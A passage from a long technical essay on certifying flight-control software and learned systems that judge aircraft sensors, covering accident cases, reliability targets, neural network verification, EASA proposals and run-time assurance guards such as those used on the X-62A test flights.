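The correct action started the warning and the wrong one stopped it. The BEA found that at least twice, the pilot flying appeared to respond to the returning warning by raising the nose.

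This rule was repeatable, fast and traceable to a sensible purpose, but the pilots could not anticipate its effect. The rule probably did not decide the outcome, because the BEA thought it was already too late to regain control when the warning began to come and go. The interruptions may still have made it harder for the captain to understand what was happening.

The pilots' actions after the autopilot disconnected mattered more, but other features of the aircraft made their task harder. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times and may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up. In alternate law, the A330 can also slow down and stall without any further pull on the stick, so the pilot loses a cue that a conventional aircraft would give. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude.

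The Rensselaer group's test on the flight's data showed that enough information remained on board to estimate the airspeed. Estimating it did not require a learned system, and neither did a plain message that the airspeeds were unreliable, which alone might have helped the crew find the right procedure.

The BEA recommended that EASA review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. Owain Glyndwr (2012), posting on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, cites a European certification rule that requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to roughly the angle at which it began. The rule would effectively prohibit a cut-off based on speed.

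### The A320 recall of November 2025

Even a correct rule can give a wrong result if something corrupts the computer's data. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in the computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. For example, an angle of attack of 2° can be stored as the eight-bit number 00000010. If a particle flips the third bit from the left, the number becomes 00100010, and the program would use 34° instead.

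On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost altitude only briefly, but it diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need.

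Airbus asked airlines to update about 6,000 aircraft, and EASA ordered them to do so before the first flight on 30 November (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). The problem concerned the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll. EASA (2025) listed version L104 as affected and L103+ as acceptable. US authorities also ordered the computers to be replaced or modified (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

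Software can't block radiation, but it can affect how much damage a flipped bit does. For example, a program can compare several copies of an important value before using it. New software can also make the problem worse. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests that a condition added to a program could be more sensitive to flipped bits than the older code. The contributor also warns against describing the recall as just a return to old software, because EASA's order allowed airlines to replace or modify the computer.

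The cause is less certain than with the A330's filter. EASA (2026) calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and says that in the worst case an unwanted elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The ATSB had also considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the false data on Qantas flight 72, but lacked enough evidence to decide.

A neural network would have the same problem because its parameters also sit in memory. A flipped bit in one of them could change many later answers until the computer reloaded the correct value. Repeatability therefore depends on the hardware and on checks for corrupted data, both for written rules and for networks.

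### What engineers can repair

Critics of fixed rules can point out that the A330's filter and stall warning both worked as designed. Their designers had not planned for two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, or for a stalled aircraft with a measured airspeed below 60 knots. The voting rule at Perpignan also worked as designed when it rejected the working vane because the two frozen ones agreed. Someone with a general understanding of flight would know that an airliner's angle of attack cannot jump from 2° to 50° and back within a second in steady cruise. A learned system with the same understanding might reject such a reading even if nobody had listed that fault.

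But written rules could have done this too. The ATSB names several that would have prevented the Qantas failure or reduced its effect, including a check on the range of each vane's reading and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. The engineers left them out because they had not identified a need for them, and each extra check would have made the system more complex. A learned system might detect more of the faults that nobody has listed, but it could also reject unusual readings that are correct.

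The best argument for written rules is that engineers can trace what went wrong after a failure. Airbus could feed the suspected vane readings into a simulation and reproduce the recorded elevator movement, including the 4° and 6° contributions from the two automatic functions. This showed exactly which step had failed.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus gave A330 crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. On 27 December 2008 another Qantas A330 had the same kind of failure. Its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. By November 2009 Qantas's whole A330 fleet had interim software without the 1.2-second period. Airbus also checked how its computers handled other flight data and corrected several weaknesses that had not yet caused an accident.

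Engineers could replay a frozen network's mistake just as exactly, provided they had recorded all its inputs. Explaining and repairing the mistake would be harder. Retraining can change many parameters at once, so it might correct one mistake and introduce others on flights the network had handled well. Engineers could instead put a written rule in front of the network to catch the known error, but that rule would need the same analysis as any other.

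The difference is one of degree, since the Qantas flaw came from a repair to a written rule. Still, an engineer who changes one step of a short rule can identify and examine every mode the change affects, while one who retrains a network has to rely more on testing, unless a proof covers the behaviour in question.

Reconstructing an accident also has limits. The ATSB established how the filter turned spikes into a pitch-down, but never found what triggered the spikes. Preventing a repeat of the Air France crew's reactions was even harder, because changes to training cannot guarantee how the next crew will respond to a surprise.

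Every aircraft of a type can run the same software, which makes fleet-wide repairs possible but also lets the whole fleet share a flaw. The A330's filter had been in service for about 16 years before the right pair of spikes exposed its flaw. Identical copies of a neural network would also share any flaw. The filter, however, had a long record of use, and its flaw is known to have affected only one flight. No learned system has a comparable record of doing the same job on airliners.

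## Showing that a system is safe enough to fly

Regulators have to decide whether flight software is safe before it has a service record. Their target for the most dangerous failures is so strict that testing cannot show whether a system meets it. Approval therefore depends largely on how engineers develop and analyse the software, and both are harder with a learned system.

### One in a billion flight hours

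The main principle of *AC 25.1309-1*, the FAA's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, is that the worse the effects of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The worst category is a catastrophic failure condition, which is expected to cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. *Section 25.1709* applies the same two requirements to wiring. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced the current US rule for the systems of large aircraft.

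In practice, "extremely improbable" means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

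1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Duplicate hardware can meet this target if its faults are independent. The three vanes in the earlier example would then meet it, but if 1 percent of their faults shared a cause, they would miss it by a factor of at least 100.

The target applies only to failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as less severe because it assumed that pilots would respond in time, so MCAS gained approval even though a single faulty vane could trigger it. Judgement also matters beyond severity ratings, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft of the current guidance, treats engineering and operational judgement as the basis for showing that an aircraft complies.

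### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can measure how often vanes break, because vanes wear out and corrode. Software doesn't wear out, but a design error is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the conditions that expose it occur.

DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, therefore regulates how engineers develop a program and sets no failure rate for it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote its warning that developing software to a particular level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The level depends on the worst effect an error could have:

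| Worst effect | Allowed rate for the failure condition | Software level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | A | Every condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | B | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | D | No set coverage of the code |

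Engineers start with requirements for the whole function, break them down into more detailed ones and write code to meet each one. They trace every piece of code back to a requirement and test every requirement. Then they check which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

At level A, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a monitor rejects a vane in two situations: when the reading differs from the calculated angle by more than 3° at an airspeed above 100 knots, or when the vane's unit reports a fault. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

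| Differs by more than 3° | Above 100 knots | Unit reports a fault | Vane rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the size of the difference changes between the first and second rows, so it must have changed the result. Likewise, only airspeed changes between the first and third rows, and only the fault report changes between the second and fourth, so these must also have changed the result.

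A neural network can pass code-coverage tests that show little about its behaviour. Its code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so processing one set of sensor readings may run every line. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced, which these tests do not check.

Even for written rules, the method cannot show that a requirement is right. On Qantas flight 72, the A330's software correctly followed a specification that contained the flaw.

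### 4.6 billion hours of testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

e<sup>−λT</sup>

To show with 99 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the test has to be so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it only 1 time in 100. Setting λ to 10⁻⁹ and the chance of passing to 0.01 gives

T = ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours

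One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 525,000 years. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, that contains the same figure. They add that any failure, and most changes to the software, would restart the count.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also examined evidence besides testing, including good engineering practice and duplicate systems. They concluded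 that even all the evidence combined could fall several orders of magnitude short of showing that a system is this reliable.

Even a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 150 years to reach 4.6 billion hours. If the flaw in the A330's filter had never caused a pitch-down in 28 million flight hours, that record would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate of such events was below about one in 9 million hours.

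Simulation can supply the required test hours. Ten thousand processors, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time, would finish in 19 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made far more testing feasible. But they point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is reliable and evaluates each result correctly. For example, a simulator that never produced two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would not have exposed the A330's flaw, however long it ran.

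Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to correct errors and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an experiment they cite, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as researchers removed errors from a program. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after they removed 23 errors, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

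The other shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

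According to Daniels and Tudor, a later analysis of the same experiment found that three separate versions voting together were still 5 to 9 times as reliable as one. They also report that EASA will not accept a good development process as the only protection against a shared error that could cause a total loss of flight controls, and that the FAA and EASA disagree about whether to require different software. Voting among neural networks would be similarly vulnerable to shared errors if they had all learned from the same flights.

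Engineers also disagree about whether it makes sense to assign software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor think the usual calculation is too optimistic because it assumes the same chance of failure on every run. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people are uncertain whether a program contains such an error, and that probabilities are the natural way to express that uncertainty. Neither side thinks ordinary testing can establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

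### What engineers gain from analysis

The testing limit applies to a five-line monitor as much as to a neural network. The monitor's advantage is that engineers can establish a lot about it without testing. For example, they can prove exactly how middle-value selection handles one bad reading.

In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) recommend techniques that engineers can describe completely in mathematics over more powerful or flexible algorithms that can be assessed only by simulation and testing. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

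Analysis can also support a different kind of claim. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice and proof are evidence that a program may contain no errors at all, which is separate from evidence that it fails rarely. Suppose engineers have good grounds to put the chance of a dangerous error in a short rule at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the rule, if it does contain one, would fail once in a million hours. The expected rate is then

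1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion hours

Testing for 4.6 million hours could support the second number, but the first depends on judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

This argument is of little use for most learned systems. A network fitted to examples nearly always makes some mistakes, so engineers cannot plausibly claim that it makes none. They would instead have to show that the mistakes are rare enough or harmless, which brings back the testing problem.

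### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification of a network starts with a property, such as "the output stays at zero for every input in this range". The verification program then tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tiny detector with two of them might calculate how suspicious a residual r is:

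score = ReLU(r − 3) + ReLU(−r − 3)

Each unit is either on or off. Both are off exactly when r is between −3 and 3, and the score is then exactly zero. The detector therefore never raises an alarm for a residual within 3°, even at values that nobody has tested.

Two units have four combinations of on and off. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verification program has to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

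The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. According to *Reluplex* (2017), its decision table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each has 300 ReLUs and, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), about 13,000 parameters.

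The Reluplex method can prove properties of these networks exactly. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) refers to ten desired properties. One is that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Later methods are faster. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) follows a range of inputs through the network. Suppose x is between 2 and 4 and the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The first term is between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so subtracting the ranges puts the output between −1 and 3. Keeping the formulas instead gives x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The method also worked on larger networks that classify handwritten digits.

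Exact proofs can take too long even for networks of this size. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), the exact check of one property ran out of time on three of the ACAS Xu networks. Other researchers have verified image-recognition networks with over 100 million parameters, but mostly against small changes to individual pictures, which is a much narrower property.

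The fault-detector proofs described earlier (Ghanipoor et al., 2025; Taheri et al., 2026) set general limits on a network's output or errors. Neither proof shows that a detector will identify every fault or avoid false alarms.

Engineers could verify a small sensor-checking network exactly. If the earlier network with four readings used 20 ReLUs, it would have about a million on-off combinations. A computer that took a thousandth of a second to check each one could check them all in about 17 minutes. The check would also find the network's false alarm in a headwind, but only if the engineers had thought to include wind in the property being checked.

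Even the smallest general-purpose language model in the earlier test of sensor data against a person's claims had 4 billion parameters, about 300,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It accepts almost any text, so engineers cannot describe its possible inputs as ranges of five numbers. They would also find it difficult to state what they have to prove, and faster verification programs would not solve that problem. They can express "do not choose 'clear of conflict' when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" in mathematics, but not "give a mechanic's note the right weight".

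### What regulators propose

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, and set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. It will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

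In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told Halldale's training magazine that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow a certified system to learn during operation. Developers would have to train new versions on the ground and introduce them through a documented process. Taheri and colleagues' detector would not qualify in its current form because it keeps learning in use.

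EASA sets out its longer-term thinking in a Concept Paper, which is guidance and not law. Proposed Issue 03 of the paper came out on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and said the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. The levels below come from a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a conference in Kuala Lumpur. The sensor functions are examples.

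| Level | What the AI does | Possible sensor function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information, with no link to a decision | Collects suspect readings for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person understand or decide | Tells the pilots that vane 1 is probably wrong |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Stops using vane 1, and the pilots can reverse this |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Stops using vane 1 with nobody supervising |

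The same paper acknowledges that engineers may be unable to break a learned system's behaviour down into detailed requirements, as they do with ordinary software. EASA's main substitute is learning assurance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains that developers would have to show that their training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the system works on cases outside those data. They would also have to define an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred within that domain.

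Representative data for judging sensors are hard to obtain. If engineers describe the domain with eight quantities, such as speed, weight and wind, and divide each into ten ranges, there are 100 million combinations. The 100 hours of test flights behind Airbus's virtual sensor contain 360,000 seconds, so one sample per second would cover less than 0.4 percent of the combinations, even if every sample fell in a different one. Many combinations are physically impossible or unimportant, but the domain also has to include sensor faults, which nobody can list completely.

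A further difficulty is that an aircraft uses its sensors to determine whether it is inside the operational domain. If the domain starts at 150 knots and ice has blocked the pitot tubes, the aircraft may be outside the domain while its instruments show that it is inside. A system that reads X-ray images of aircraft parts, for example, does not have this problem.

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list language models as an example of hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit logic or knowledge. According to the essay, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 could allow ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. It reportedly excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any task, because nobody can certify it at present. A current language model is therefore not automatically excluded,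 but its developers would struggle to show that its training text, which they gathered for many other purposes, is complete and correct for air-data faults.

The earlier Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper gives four examples from aircraft design and operations: visual landing guidance, radio-frequency suggestions, automatic taxiing and a virtual assistant for pilots. None of them is a system for judging air data. In 2024, EASA expected systems that share decisions with people around 2035, and autonomous ones in commercial aviation only after 2050. It based the later date on the state of AI at the time, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

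The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI is not yet mature enough for regulators to give it even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work if nobody can follow how they reach decisions.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Warwick notes in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that the EU and the US struggle to align their aviation rules because their rulemaking processes are so different.

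Detailed methods are supposed to come from industry. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a standard for AI in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Until then, manufacturers can agree on special conditions with a regulator for a particular project. EASA was already using its first two concept papers this way in 2023.

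### Lives saved and lives risked

Critics of such strict requirements can argue that a learned system should be compared with today's aircraft rather than with perfection. If the system would prevent more crashes than it caused, keeping it out would lead to more deaths. Regulators also approved MCAS and the A330's filter under the existing process. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop asks whether the usual reliability target is necessary, since testing before use cannot confirm that a system meets it.

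EASA accepts part of this argument. It told the Kuala Lumpur conference that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, though AI must not lower safety expectations. Under traditional certification, regulators consider only what happens when a system fails and give no credit for accidents the system prevents. According to the essay on Proposed Issue 03, EASA would let a system with a proven net safety benefit meet requirements one level less strict, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

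An example shows why EASA might stop there. Suppose sensor faults cause one crash in 100 million flight hours under today's rules, and a learned system would prevent nine out of ten of them but cause new crashes at an unknown rate. The system would save lives overall if it caused fewer than 9 crashes in a billion hours. To show this with 99 percent confidence, it would have to fly for about 510 million hours without causing a crash, which would take the fleet of 10,000 aircraft 17 years. Even 50 percent confidence would require 77 million hours. Relaxing the one-in-a-billion target makes the evidence easier to collect, but nobody could collect it before the system enters service.

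Supporters of the standard can also point to aviation's safety record. Strigini (2025) describes scheduled air transport as remarkably safe, though it questions how manufacturers can claim as fact that they meet a one-in-a-billion requirement. Many things contribute to that record, including duplicate hardware, trained pilots and fairly simple software, and the record does not show which of them could safely change. Because crashes are already rare, a new system can prevent only a few, while a flaw shared by a whole fleet could cause several before anyone identified it.

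Littlewood and Strigini describe another option, which is to openly accept a less strict target, at least for a system's first years in service. The public and its representatives would then decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers would not have to claim more than their evidence supports. This seems more honest than approving a system based on a number nobody can check, although passengers might not agree to it.

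The objection is much stronger for systems whose failures would do less harm. The table gives the failure-free hours needed to show each target rate with 99 percent confidence, and how long the fleet of 10,000 aircraft would take to fly them:

| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate | Hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 150 years |
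| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 18 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 6 days |

If the worst effect of a wrong diagnosis were only major, 100 aircraft could collect the hours in about a year and a half. According to the essay, EASA would allow "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. A sensor judge could record its diagnoses without showing them to the pilots, and engineers could later compare them with what the sensors had done. Most of those hours would contain no sensor fault, so they would measure false alarms far better than missed faults. They also could not show how pilots would react to a wrong diagnosis on their displays.

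## How much authority a learned system could have

How reliable a learned system has to be depends on what its mistakes can do, and designers can limit that. For example, a system can lower the nose by itself if it gives the flight controls its own estimate of the angle of attack, but not if it only sends messages to the pilots.

### From a message to the controls

A system that judges sensors could have any of four roles, listed here in order of increasing authority:

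| Role | Effect of a wrong judgement | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a conflict | Pilots run a checklist for nothing, or get no alert | Pilots, by ignoring the message |
| Rank explanations for the crew | Pilots may switch off a working sensor | Pilots, if they notice the mistake |
| Exclude a sensor | Computers lose a good reading and may rely on a bad one | Pilots, if they have a message and a switch |
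| Fly on its own estimate | Control surfaces respond to a false angle | Pilots or another computer, within seconds |

On EASA's scale, flagging and ranking are level 1. The other roles are level 2 or 3, depending on how closely people supervise them.

The flight from Bilbao involved mistakes in both of the middle two roles. The technicians' first message led the crew to switch off the wrong unit, and the computers had already excluded the only working vane. On Qantas flight 72, the computers acted on a false angle reading, and for 1.8 seconds the captain could not counter them with the stick.

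Authority also depends on how far a system may move the controls and how much evidence it needs first. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) describes how Boeing changed both for MCAS. Originally, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6°, and only if the aircraft was also under a high g-force. After low-speed tests, Boeing allowed 2.5° at low speed and dropped the g-force check, so MCAS could move the stabiliser about four times as far based on a single vane's reading.

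### A simple guard for a complex controller

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes how to use a controller that nobody can verify. In his design, called Simplex, the complex controller normally runs the system, and a switching rule hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance.

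In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but unverified. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not change them, and it has a time limit. If its answer is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. Checking the answer takes far less computation than sorting. A list of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons to check, while a simple sorting method may need 499,500.

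A flight control command is harder to check because there may be no single correct answer. Simplex therefore accepts any command that leaves the aircraft in a state the simple controller can still recover from.

Suppose the aircraft must stay above a certain altitude. The simple controller takes one second to respond and then pulls up at 1.5 g. Of this, 1 g supports the aircraft's weight, and the remaining 0.5 g (16 feet per second squared) slows the descent. An aircraft descending at v feet per second loses this much height before it levels off:

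v + v² ÷ (2 × 16)

At 50 feet per second, or 3,000 feet per minute, that is 128 feet. At twice that speed, it is about 410 feet. The switching rule has to act before the remaining height falls below the value for the current speed. Until then, the complex controller can fly without restriction, and engineers do not have to understand how it makes its decisions.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal control software is complex, and its secondary software is based on control laws the 747 had used for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can handle.

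Later designs relax some of the requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of requiring proof in advance that the backup controller is safe. In the paper's simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

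The complex controller can also be a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of a system that monitors fighter pilots and takes over if they are about to hit the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system's backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The 2023 paper describes run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

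### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers behind such a guard. Learned systems controlled its X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The flights included mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

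The guard was much older than the learned systems. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that it dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the guard disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots could also disconnect the controller, but never had to during the dogfights.

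These flights show that an unverified controller can fly a real aircraft aggressively with acceptable risk if it has a good guard and a test pilot. They are weaker evidence of how well the controller would do alone. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that ran the programme, said the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations.

In September 2024 the X-62A tested a newer guard, which blends commands instead of switching between controllers. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the rule:

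command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, λ is 1. If the pilot pushes for 0.5 g near the minimum altitude, the backup commands 1.5 g, and λ is 0.7, the aircraft gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.2 g.

The guard supervised a human pilot, who tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test he tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and the guard kept the aircraft between those altitudes. It also kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace while he repeatedly banked towards it.

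The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the guard's model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot and guard gave opposing commands. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft flying in still air at zero angle of attack. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack, partly because the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

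### The guard needs sensors too

None of these tests gave the guard a false reading. In the altitude example, the guard takes control at 128 feet above the minimum. If its altimeter reads 200 feet too high, it takes control at 72 feet below the minimum, even though its software works perfectly.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test flight with a neural network behind a guard. In this design, the network, the guard, a second monitor and the pilot all receive the same reports of the aircraft's state. Hazards such as icing and the loss of GPS or other sensing could therefore mislead several of these recipients at once.

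Simple guards on airliners have already failed in this way. The A321's protection at Bilbao responded as designed to false angle-of-attack readings, and MCAS did much the same.

The problem is worse when the learned system's job is to judge the sensors. Suppose it reports that the left vane, which reads 26°, is wrong and that the true angle is 5°. A guard that uses the left vane will reject this, and one that uses the right vane will accept it. Either way, the result depends on which vane the guard's designers chose in advance to trust, so the guard cannot check whether the learned system is right.

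One solution is to give the guard independent evidence, such as an angle calculated from the lift equation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different kinds of sensing share fewer causes of failure. The other is to allow only actions that are safe under every explanation not yet ruled out. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows for radio networks that a guard can stay safe by accounting for every state that fits its data, though it will sometimes interrupt a controller that was doing no harm.

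Damage to the aircraft is a separate problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may not work after a physical failure, because its simple controller was designed for an undamaged system.

### A design for two vanes that disagree

Suppose the 70-tonne example aircraft is climbing away from the airport at 220 knots with its flaps up. The left vane reads 27° and the right one 6°. The nose is 12° above the horizon, and the inertial units show a climb of 2,300 feet per minute, which at this speed is a climb angle of 6°.

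There are three explanations. The left vane may be wrong and the aircraft flying normally, the right vane may be wrong and the aircraft stalled, or both vanes may be wrong. A cautious design could work like this:

1. At once, a written rule stops every automatic function that would lower the nose because of the angle of attack. The stall warning stays on.
2. Over the next two seconds, the rule compares each vane with the aircraft's motion. At 27°, with the nose at 12°, the aircraft would be descending at 15° and would lose about 190 feet. Instead it gains nearly 80. The lift equation gives 5.8°. The rule rejects the left vane, removes its data from the airspeed and altitude calculations and silences the false stall warning.
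3. During the next few minutes, the learned system looks for a cause in the flight data and the maintenance notes. It might report that mechanics replaced the left vane the previous night, or that workers washed the aircraft and the right vane may freeze later.
4. The automatic functions stay off until mechanics have checked both vanes on the ground.

The first step leaves the pilots without automatic help for two seconds if the aircraft really is stalling. But an unnecessary push towards the ground would probably be worse at this height.

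The learned system may add explanations to the guard's list but not remove any. If it wrongly flags the right vane as suspect, the automatic functions stay off, as they would have anyway. If it could remove an explanation, a single mistake might allow a dangerous command. It also cannot turn off the stall warning, because wrongly flagging a sensor would then be dangerous too.

The pilots could still act on the learned system's bad advice by switching to the left displays, where the airspeed may be false. To make this less likely, the message should show the readings, such as "left 27°, right 6°, calculated 6°", beside the conclusion.

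This case is easy because the false reading is far from the true value. Suppose instead that the aircraft has slowed to 165 knots and the vanes read 12° and 17°. The wing stalls at about 13.6°. The lift equation gives 11.8°, but if the true airspeed is only 10 knots lower than the reading, the aircraft is already stalling. The guard cannot rule out either vane, and no action is safe under both explanations. The guard has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary nose-down push against the harm of a missed stall, and the balance depends on height.

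Critics could fairly say that the learned system does very little in this design. When simple physics identifies the faulty vane, a written rule can act without the learned system. Better judgement would be most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous, but the guard cannot check the system's judgement then, so it must keep the system from moving the controls. The learned system is most useful for finding causes and for warning of trouble early, while the crew still has time to check.

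### When pilot and automation disagree

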